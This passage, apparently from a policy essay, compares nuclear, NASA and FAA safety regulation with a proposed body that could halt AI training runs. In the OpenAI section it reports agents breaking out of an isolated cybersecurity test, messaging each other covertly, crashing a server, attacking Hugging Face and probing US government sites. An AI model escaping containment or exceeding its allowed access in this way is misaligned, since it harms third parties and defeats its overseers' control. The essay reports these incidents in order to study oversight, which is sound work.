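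The timing of the cost increases also makes it hard to blame a single accident or agency. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs in seven countries stopped falling and began to rise rapidly in the late 1960s and 1970s. In some places, this happened before Three Mile Island and even before the NRC existed.

All seven countries required reactors to have a licence, yet trends in reactor costs differed widely between them. This suggests that a veto alone does not price a technology out of the market. How a regulator uses the veto and how often it changes its requirements probably matter more.

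### How many lives has less nuclear power cost?

Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated how many more people air pollution would have killed if fossil fuels had supplied the electricity that nuclear plants produced between 1971 and 2009. Their average estimate is 1.84 million. World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear* gives their upper estimate as more than 7.5 million, and reports that the largest source of uncertainty is the number of deaths per unit of fossil-fuel electricity.

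The study estimates the lives saved by plants that were built, so we can't use it to work out how many more plants a less cautious regulator would have allowed. But if the world had produced 10% more nuclear electricity over those four decades, and the extra had replaced the same fuels, about 184,000 more lives would have been saved.

Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained an algorithm to predict how much electricity each German power plant would have produced in each hour if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. The researchers estimated that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by local air pollution.

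*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020), an earlier version of the study, put the cost at about $12 billion a year. The often-repeated figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, as in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, comes from that version. The revised cost estimate is quite a bit lower, so the death figure is probably too high as well.

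Even so, the researchers argue that the risk of an accident could not justify the closures unless policymakers greatly overestimated it, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose a major accident in Germany would cost €300 billion. Makarin and colleagues cite a risk of core damage of about 1 in 20,000 per year for each reactor of the older type. For the ten reactors that Germany had closed by 2017, this gives an expected loss of €150 million a year. The historical rate is higher, at three major accidents in roughly 15,000 reactor-years up to 2011, and gives an expected loss of €600 million a year. That is still only a fifth of the lowest estimate of what the closures cost.

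*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that fossil fuels replaced nuclear power in Japan after the Fukushima accident, which raised electricity prices. People used less energy as a result, and more of them died in very cold weather. Summarizing the research, the Cato Institute (2020) compares these deaths with an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. If the results hold for the whole country, higher prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident did. Help with heating bills might have prevented many of those deaths without restarting any reactors.

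The evacuation may itself have been overcautious, since it killed more than nine times as many people as the radiation is expected to kill. But this comparison doesn't count the deaths that the evacuation prevented by sparing some people higher doses.

Makarin and colleagues produced the largest estimate. They compared the growth of nuclear power in 34 countries before and after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and found that the average country added about 0.3 fewer reactors a year afterwards. Over 38 years that comes to

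0.301 × 34 × 38 = 389

They then used satellite data to measure how much the air improved in nearby cities when a nuclear plant opened, and calculated that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 318 million years of life worldwide.

The researchers warn against taking this number literally. The 389 counts missing reactors, while the 816,000 is the benefit of a whole plant. Plants have about two reactors on average, so correcting this alone might halve the total. The method also attributes the whole slowdown since 1986 to Chernobyl, including 173 missing plants in the United States. Utilities there had ordered no new reactors since 1978, so most of the American slowdown must have had other causes.

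### Governments and voters made most of these decisions

The German closures were a political decision. An earlier government had planned to close every reactor, Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures, and after Fukushima about 250,000 people protested. In 2015, 81% of Germans still supported the policy. Deschenes, one of the researchers, suggests in *Out of phase* (2022) that support was high partly because people can easily picture a nuclear accident but struggle to trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station.

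This is good evidence that people overlook forgone benefits, but it concerns the public and the politicians who answer to it. It doesn't show that safety officials block too much when the decision is theirs. A regulator that studied the risks closely might even have kept the German reactors open.

Japan's reactors shut down one after another for routine inspections, and at first national and local politicians kept most of them closed. From 2013, a new regulator also had to approve each restart under stricter rules. The deaths from higher prices therefore resulted partly from politics and partly from the regulator's veto, and the study doesn't separate the two.

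After Chernobyl, the nuclear industry's competitors helped turn opinion against nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues found that members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, a link that had not existed before the accident. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to make more speeches against nuclear power. They did not make more speeches about health or clean air in general, which makes it less likely that they had simply become more worried about safety.

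In Leaver's model the regulated firm publicises a regulator's mistakes. In the nuclear case a rival industry shaped the publicity, and it had a strong incentive to draw attention to the danger of nuclear power without mentioning that of coal. AI companies outside a joint lab might do the same to the lab after an accident, particularly if its models competed with theirs.

### Davis-Besse, where the regulator allowed a damaged reactor to run

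In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lids of some reactor vessels. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by 31 December. One of these was Davis-Besse in Ohio, whose owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep it running until its planned refuelling at the end of March 2002. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by the deadline. The agency then shelved the order and accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

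After the reactor stopped, workers found cracks and, on 7 March, a hole in the lid where leaking coolant had corroded the metal. Nuclear Engineering International describes the hole as four inches by five and six inches deep. It went through the carbon steel to the stainless steel lining underneath, which held. Investigators found that signs of corrosion had been present since at least 1998. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, calls this the country's most serious nuclear safety issue since Three Mile Island.

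The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they were concerned about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, as ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reports. At the time, more than 20 years before Congress told the NRC to change its mission, one of the agency's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated. The NRC (2003) replied that the inspector general's report was "seriously inaccurate and misleading". It argued that preparing the order had been prudent and that the compromise had then made the order unnecessary.

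The decision may have been defensible given what the staff knew, since they were thinking about cracks and didn't know about the hole. Suppose that closing the plant 47 days early would have cost $1 million a day, and that a major accident would have cost $100 billion. The halting threshold is then about 1 in 2,100, so letting the plant run was right if the chance of such an accident during those weeks was lower.

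But the NRC should have known about the problem, because GAO found that its inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion without recognising their importance or fully reporting them. The compromise allowed less than seven more weeks of operation, whereas the corrosion that caused the hole had been developing for years, so the failure to notice it was probably the more serious mistake. Better information would have helped more than a stricter threshold. The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of GAO's report was not balanced.

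Davis-Besse is a single case, and nobody was hurt. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has a reputation for overregulating the nuclear industry, gave way when a company that would lose money from a shutdown argued against one. The managers of a joint lab could put the same kind of pressure on a safety body.

### What carries over to training runs

A safety body would probably accumulate requirements much as the NRC has. Each time a model did something alarming, the body could add a test for it, and few people would want to be responsible for removing one. Suppose that each test wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, that the tests are independent, and that any flag halts a run. With one test, the body halts 2% of harmless runs. With 10 tests it halts 18%, and with 30 tests it halts 45%. Each new test would look harmless when the body adopted it, because it would raise the total by at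 most two percentage points. The thirtieth test might still be worth having if it caught dangers that the other 29 missed, but someone would have to check whether it did.

A rule that a lab must make its models as safe as it reasonably can would, like ALARA, set no point at which the lab has done enough. Putting a price on safety improvements would be harder than under ALARA, because engineers can measure a dose of radiation, but there is no agreed unit for the danger of a model.

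Blocking something new can also prolong the use of something old. Makarin and colleagues found that Chernobyl raised the average age of reactors in democracies by 3.75 years relative to those in other countries. The democracies had stopped building reactors but still needed the electricity, so they kept running older designs with a higher risk of accidents. Similarly, if a safety body halted a training run that would have produced a safer model, people would keep using the less safe one. This would not apply if the halted model was dangerous mainly because it was more capable.

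Rule changes would probably do less damage to a training run than to a reactor under construction. A run lasts weeks or months, so fewer rules can change during it, and a lab can reload a checkpoint more easily than a builder can tear out concrete.

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on the size of the risk. By the time Germany closed its reactors, the world had decades of operating records, and Chernobyl had shown roughly how bad an accident could be. Researchers also knew what would replace the lost electricity and could estimate how many people the replacement would kill. The rough calculation for Germany needed a failure rate, the harm from the worst accident and the harm from doing without the reactors. A safety body deciding whether to halt a frontier training run would have to guess the equivalent of all three.

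## When safety bodies block too little

A safety body can suffer for saying no, although the overcaution argument assumes it loses almost nothing by doing so. Many safety bodies sit inside the organisation they police, or rely on it for money, staff or information, and the people they stop can make refusal unpleasant. Even the NRC, a separate agency, gave way to a company's timetable at Davis-Besse.

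### Challenger and the reversed burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected a night well below freezing, and cold stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the joints in the boosters. The engineers wanted to wait until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous launch.

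Thiokol could have stopped the launch. A NASA manager on the conference call said that he would not launch against its advice, but that the advice appalled him. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, the company approved the launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

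Normally a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. The engineers told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that on that night they felt they had to prove the joint would fail, and they couldn't. When the evidence is poor, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. This reversal therefore raised the threshold for halting the launch from a modest chance of disaster to near certainty.

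The evidence was also stronger than it looked. The commission found heat damage to the rings on every launch below 61°F, but on only four of the 21 launches at or above that temperature. The people on the call had mostly looked at the flights with damage, which hid the pattern.

Delaying Challenger's launch would have cost little compared with losing the shuttle. Suppose a day's delay cost $2 million. Challenger's replacement, Endeavour, cost about $1.7 billion. Even without counting the crew's lives, the delay would have been worthwhile if warmer weather lowered the chance of disaster by more than about one in 850.

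NASA had safety staff, but nobody invited them to the call about whether to launch Challenger. The commission found that safety offices at two NASA centres reported to the organisations whose work they were meant to check. The officials who gave the final approval never heard that Thiokol had first advised against launching. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, after flying nine in 1985.

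The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers followed the rules, and had gradually come to see damaged O-rings as normal because earlier damage had done no harm. She doubts that they knowingly traded safety for the schedule. If she is right, freeing the safety staff from schedule pressure might not have been enough, because staff who sat through the same reviews could have got used to the damage too.

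### Columbia and the authority that followed

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. NASA engineers couldn't tell how badly it had damaged the wing, so they tried three times to get the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit. Managers turned down or cancelled the requests. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up while re-entering the atmosphere, and another seven astronauts died.

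The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same reversal. Managers wanted the engineers to show that they needed photographs of the shuttle in orbit, which was hard to do before they had seen any. Getting the photographs would have taken little effort, and the board thought a rescue by another shuttle, though difficult, might have been possible.

Safety staff attended the meetings this time, but said very little. Managers were working to launch an important part of the International Space Station in February 2004, and NASA had sent them a screensaver that counted down to the launch date. If they had classed the foam as a serious safety problem, they might have had to delay the next flights.

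The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the technical requirements, decide on every waiver and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA set up a version in 2005 and reorganised it the next year. Specialists in engineering, safety and health could now refuse exceptions to the rules in their field and take disagreements up their own chain of command. The head of NASA could still overrule them.

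In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they were still worried that foam could damage it. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch anyway. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would create more schedule pressure later, since the shuttles were due to retire in 2010. The two officials recorded their objection but did not appeal, partly because they agreed that the crew could shelter on the station.

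Discovery came back safely, but that is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since even risky flights usually do. The reform still mattered, because Griffin had to overrule the objection openly in 2006 and give his reasons, whereas the 1986 objection never reached the people in charge.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of airliner before it carries passengers. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees and decides whether to promote them.

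The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. A faulty reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without training pilots in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required that training. A House of Representatives committee found that in 2013 Boeing staff decided to present MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and training. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed. The committee also found that the MAX programme kept countdown clocks in a conference room.

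A 2016 Boeing survey comes close to measuring the pressure on employees who did the FAA's work. Of those who answered, 39% had seen potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey doesn't show how many then approved something they shouldn't have.

The FAA's own staff knew too little to make up for this. The employees who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual didn't know that Boeing had made it more powerful. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the plane only once China, the European Union and many others had done so.

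Then the FAA became much stricter. It grounded the MAX for 20 months and took back from Boeing the job of certifying each new plane as it left the factory. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who do certification work on its behalf. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency limited production to 38 planes a month. By late 2025 it had raised the limit to 42 and let Boeing certify some of its own planes again.

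Some of this strictness reflected what the regulator had learned, since two crashes within five months are strong evidence that a plane is dangerous. But inspecting each finished aircraft could not have revealed a fault in the design they all shared. The regulator probably adopted that measure partly to be seen acting, although later manufacturing defects at Boeing gave it a better justification.

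### Workers who may stop the job but don't

Many oil companies and construction firms give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would give much the same right to a project's technical staff. In 2010 the RAD Group, a consultancy that sells safety training, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in several industries. The employees said they stepped in about 39% of the time when they saw a colleague doing something unsafe. A common reason for keeping quiet was that the other person might get angry or defensive.

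People tend to overstate their own good behavior in such surveys, so the true share may be lower. Many of these acts were also probably minor, and speaking to a colleague is easier than stopping a whole site. An engineer who halted a frontier training run would be interrupting the lab's most expensive activity, with weaker evidence of danger than a missing safety harness provides.

### What OpenAI's safety committee can do

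OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is probably the closest thing at an AI company to a safety body with a veto. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) when it restructured, the committee effectively has a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security, and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see the information it receives.

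Delaware obtained the same commitments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. This role gives at least one outside official a legal reason to complain if the committee is too lax.

Both texts mention halting releases. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it is unclear whether the committee could stop a training run, because OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's approval right.

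The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony. Kolter added that nobody had pushed back. This may mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for what the company will accept. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how long the delays were and what prompted them.

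The campaign also found no public sign that the committee's part-time members had their own staff, so they presumably depend on the company to tell them what is going wrong. The company's own capacity to assess risks is also in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported that the team assessing catastrophic risks had been broken up, while OpenAI insists that the team remains.

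In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the preceding weeks. Agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and restarted the tests three days later, and the attack came after that. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

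Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about any of these warnings. If it did not, the strength of its veto made no difference.

OpenAI became more cautious afterwards. In August, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company had paused some of its training. It restarted its largest run on 28 August. In September it paused the training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counts this as the second halt in three months and reports that the company expects more. Days later OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at its tasks, and the head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press'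 *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers and does not mention the committee.

So an AI company under commercial pressure will sometimes stop training without an outside veto. But both pauses came after incidents, much as the FAA's strictness did.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

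On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, carried by ABC News, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs because they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

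In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and says he followed the rules at the time, which the company was still working out. Balesni was seeking agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable, and says senior people knew and supported this. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

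OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to decide between these accounts. A company that guards dangerous technology must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and safety researchers can break rules like anyone else. The effect on other staff depends more on what those staff believe than on who is right. Korbak and colleagues fear that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and unsure what is allowed. If so, the committee will hear about fewer problems, because it relies on such people to notice them. None of the three could stop a training run, but they were among the people who might have given the committee reasons to stop one.

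### When fear of blame wins and when the schedule wins

Whoever orders a halt to training faces complaints the same day, while blame for an accident usually comes later and is shared among many people.

The earlier blame formula can take account of this. Let a be the total blame for an accident, s the share that one official expects to bear, d a discount because it comes later, and c the unpleasantness of ordering a halt. An official who cared only about these things would halt a run when the probability of serious harm is above

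c / (s × d × a)

Suppose a is 1,000, c is 1 and the correct threshold is 0.1%. If all the blame fell on the official immediately, s and d would both be 1, and the official would choose exactly 0.1%. If ten people shared the blame equally and the official cared half as much about it because it was years away, the threshold would be 1/50, or 2%. The official would then approve runs up to 20 times as dangerous as the correct limit allows. If the blame stayed this diluted but the people who want the run lost almost all their influence over the official, so that c fell to 0.01, the threshold would drop to 0.02%, a fifth of the correct level.

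Fear of blame is therefore likely to outweigh schedule pressure when an accident would follow soon after the decision, one person signs the approval, and the people who want to proceed have little power over that person. The reverse is likely when harm is rare or slow to appear, many people sign, and the managers who want to proceed control the official's pay, budget or information. A recent accident makes blame seem more immediate, so it will probably make officials more cautious for a while.

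NASA and Boeing fit the second description fairly well, but they are a biased sample. Investigators examined them because people had died, and nobody sets up a commission to study a needless postponement. NASA had already postponed the Challenger launch several times that month, including for bad weather and a faulty hatch. The disasters prove that schedule pressure can outweigh fear of blame, but not how often it does.

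Defenders of the overcaution argument can reply that these bodies were controlled by the organizations they oversaw, and that a formally independent body would face no schedule pressure, only the fear of blame. This is partly right, because someone whose job and budget don't depend on the lab has less to fear from its managers. The example above shows how such a person could become too strict. The overcaution argument is therefore strongest against the most independent bodies.

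But a formally independent safety body can still depend on others in several ways. The FAA was a separate agency but still had to learn about MCAS from Boeing. NASA's safety officers had their own chain of command, but it ended with an administrator who had a launch schedule to keep. In a joint lab, the governments that appointed the safety body would probably also be paying for the chips left idle by a veto, and their foreign ministries could regularly pressure the body's members even if the lab's managers had no power over them.

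It also matters who is appointed. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. If 100 large training runs across the industry shared the 4% equally, each would carry a risk of 0.04%. That is below the threshold in the trillion-dollar example but more than 1,000 times the one for losing the whole US population. A member with such views has a strong reason to resist the schedule regardless of who would be blamed, provided that the company's staff tell the committee what they see.

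## Mandates that name safety, benefits or both

Appointing people who worry about AI can help a safety body resist a lab's schedule, but the body's mandate usually outlasts those people. The mandate determines which reasons members can give for a decision and gives everyone else a standard for criticising the members.

Under a safety-only mandate, the body is responsible for preventing harm, and somebody else is responsible for the benefits. Under a dual mandate, the body is responsible for both. Under what might be called a reviewed mandate, the body considers only safety, but a separate reviewer weighs its decisions against the benefits. The United States gave its nuclear and aviation regulators dual mandates, ended those mandates after both regulators lost public trust, and has since partly restored the nuclear regulator's.

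### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without regulating so heavily that it held back a new industry. In the 1960s a growing number of critics argued that the AEC was too lax on radiation limits, reactor safety, plant siting and environmental protection. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs.

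In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and a new research agency took over development. That agency became part of the Department of Energy three years later (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). So the government kept promoting nuclear power, but the people promoting it no longer ran the safety reviews.

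A good argument for a safety-only mandate is that the benefits of training runs would have powerful advocates anyway, because a joint lab's managers would promote its runs whatever the safety body's mandate said. But the managers would speak for the lab, and many people who would gain from a new model have no connection with the lab.

The NRC's later record suggests that a safety-only mandate doesn't determine whether a regulator will be too cautious or too lax. Reactor costs were already rising before the NRC existed, and the NRC let a damaged reactor at Davis-Besse keep running partly to spare the owner the cost of a shutdown.

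### Why the FAA lost its duty to promote aviation

The FAA's founding law of 1958 also gave it two jobs, promoting aviation and keeping it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* that critics suggested the FAA had let the airline's cost-cutting affect safety. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to give the agency "a single primary mission: safety and only safety", which a senator quoted in the Congressional Record.

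Senator Ron Wyden, who sponsored the change, illustrated the problem in the Congressional Record's *Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization* (1996). In his example, an FAA official believes that better flight recorders would greatly improve safety, but they are very expensive. Under the dual mandate, the official has to decide whether the safety improvement is worth the cost to the industry. Wyden called this an unacceptable kind of cost-benefit analysis.

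In October 1996 the U.S. Congress made "safety and security" the "highest priorities in air commerce" and deleted the word "promoting" from the FAA's mandate. It kept the FAA's duty of "encouraging" civil aviation and extended it to new technology, although the section is headed "Elimination of dual mandate". The change therefore ranked the two duties more than it removed one.

Taken literally, Wyden's position would require any device that made flying safer, whatever it cost. The FAA has not gone that far. In 2005 it declined to require child seats for infants on planes, because some families would have driven rather than buy an extra ticket, and driving is more dangerous. An agency that puts safety first can therefore consider some of the harm its own caution causes, as long as that harm is also to safety.

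The new ranking did not keep the FAA strict either. It was in force throughout the certification of the 737 MAX, when the agency's main problem was that it got too little information from Boeing.

### How benefits returned to the mandates

Congress rewrote the FDA's mission in 1997. The first duty listed was to promote public health by "promptly and efficiently reviewing clinical research" and acting on applications in good time, and the second was to protect the public from unsafe or ineffective products. Under this wording, a late approval counts as a failure to do the job, which is close to what the agency's critics had wanted. The rewrite probably explains little of the speedup in reviews, though, because company fees had begun to pay for more reviewers five years earlier.

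Britain introduced a weaker duty that covers many regulators. Under a law passed in 2015 and in force since 2017, they must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". Under official guidance, they should not pursue growth at the expense of necessary protections. A regulator can meet this duty by considering growth and then deciding against it, so an outsider would find it hard to prove a breach.

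When the British government commissioned a review of nuclear regulation in 2025, the growth duty already covered the Environment Agency, one of the bodies that oversee nuclear sites. The review, led by the economist John Fingleton, reported that November that the system was too complex, slow and averse to small risks. It made 47 recommendations, including a single commission to lead on decisions. Evidently a general duty to consider growth had not been enough to prevent the problems it described.

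In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, the US Congress required the NRC to adopt a new mission statement committing it to regulate in a way that is "efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC's lawyers concluded that this changed how the agency should work but not what it must find before licensing a reactor (Ezell, Gamin and colleagues, 2024, *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act*). An early draft of the act would have required the NRC to "improve the general welfare", but Congress removed the phrase. The act also required the new statement to remain consistent with the 1974 law, which the Supreme Court had described as a way to stop promotion from compromising safety.

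How broadly a regulator can interpret "safety" may matter as much for overcaution as whether its mandate mentions benefits. The Breakthrough Institute had suggested that the NRC consider the harm of refusing a reactor where a fossil-fuel plant might be built instead. Ezell and colleagues, lawyers at the NRC, concluded that the agency had no legal authority to weigh social costs and benefits this broadly. In their view, the NRC could not count deaths from coal smoke when it decided whether a reactor was safe enough, although the FAA could count the deaths of families who drove instead of flying.

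In January 2025 the NRC adopted a new mission statement, under which it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology (NRC, 2025). The earlier version did not mention enabling (World Nuclear News, *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*).

### The 2025 order and the NRC's independence

In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he came close to stating the overcaution argument, accusing the NRC of guarding against "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the downsides, and pointing out that other energy sources are dangerous too. The NRC must now "consider the benefits of increased availability of, and innovation in, nuclear power" alongside safety, health and the environment.

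The rest of the order probably matters more than that sentence. The NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months. It loses fee income if it takes too long, but faces no matching penalty if it licenses a dangerous reactor. It must cut staff overall, although it may add people to license new reactors. It must also keep its independent committee of reactor experts to the legal minimum. The order sets a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

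The order required the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by late November 2026. In July the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls it possibly the most consequential in a generation. The first major change to reactor rules became final only on 22 October, a month before the deadline. It lets companies support an application with test data from reactors built for the Energy Department or the military, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). Companies must still prove that they meet the NRC's own requirements.

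Later that month the agency finalised rules for faster hearings on disputed licences. In November it announced a rule limiting the expert committee's reviews to new designs and other significant safety issues. The committee's chairman supported the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). It is too early to tell whether these rules will make reactors cheaper or less safe.

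The objections concern the NRC's independence more than its mission. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Trump fired a Democratic commissioner in June 2025 and that the agency lost more than a tenth of its staff within a year. The general counsel whose office had written the narrow reading of the ADVANCE Act resigned, and a lawyer who had just been acting general counsel at the Energy Department took over. Energy Department officials also joined a board that oversees the reforms. Three serving officials said anonymously that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. That would undo much of the 1974 split, because the Energy Department inherited the AEC's task of promoting nuclear power.

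In *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* (2025), three former heads of the NRC, Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, warned that the changes threatened the agency's safety record. Burns has been more positive about some details. He told Camacho that it was a "good thing" for NRC staff to follow a company's work with the Energy Department early on, but that the test would be whether the NRC still used its own judgment afterwards. *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), an article reposted by QOSHE, points out that several of the order's measures come from laws that both parties supported.

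We can't isolate the effect of a dual mandate from the NRC's experience, because the new mission came with deadlines, job cuts and a dismissal. A commissioner who sees a colleague fired has a new reason to avoid saying no under any mission. In the blame formula, the dismissal raises b, the personal penalty for a needless halt, and it may raise the penalty for a justified halt by just as much. Governments could give a joint lab's safety body a duty to consider benefits without also taking the power to dismiss its members at will.

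### A committed agency with a more moderate reviewer

A reviewed mandate makes different people responsible for safety and for benefits. Bubb and Warren (2012), in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, explain why a president might want this division, using a model of an agency that must search for problems before it can regulate them.

The agency first decides how hard to look, for example for a pollutant that nobody controls yet. Its effort, e, is the probability that it finds one. Effort is unpleasant, and its cost, ψ(e), rises more and more steeply. If the agency finds a problem, it chooses how strict a rule to set, s. Strictness brings society a benefit of Bs, where B is the benefit of each unit, and a cost of s²/2. The agency's payoff is

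U = γ(kBs − s²/2) − ψ(e)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the officials care about what happens to society, and k is the weight they put on the benefits of regulation relative to its costs. An agency with k = 1 weighs benefits and costs equally, while one with k = 2 counts every benefit twice.

The agency's preferred rule is s = kB, so an agency with k = 2 regulates twice as strictly as it should. An agency with k = 1 chooses the right strictness, but its officials don't search hard enough for problems, because they put in all the effort and feel only part of the gain to society. Officials with a higher k care more about each problem they find, so they look harder.

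In an example of the trade-off, the appointing president has k = 1, and answering a problem with the ideal rule is worth 100 points to the president. An agency that shares the president's values has a 10% chance of finding the problem. The agency's effort rises in proportion to what a discovery is worth to it.

| Agency's k | Who sets the rule | Chance of finding the problem | Strictness (ideal is 1) | Points if found | Average points |
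| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Agency | 10% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 1.5 | Agency | 22.5% | 1.5 | 75 | 17 |
| 2 | Agency | 40% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Reviewer with k = 1 | 30% | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | Reviewer with k = 1.22 | 34% | 1.22 | 95 | 32 |

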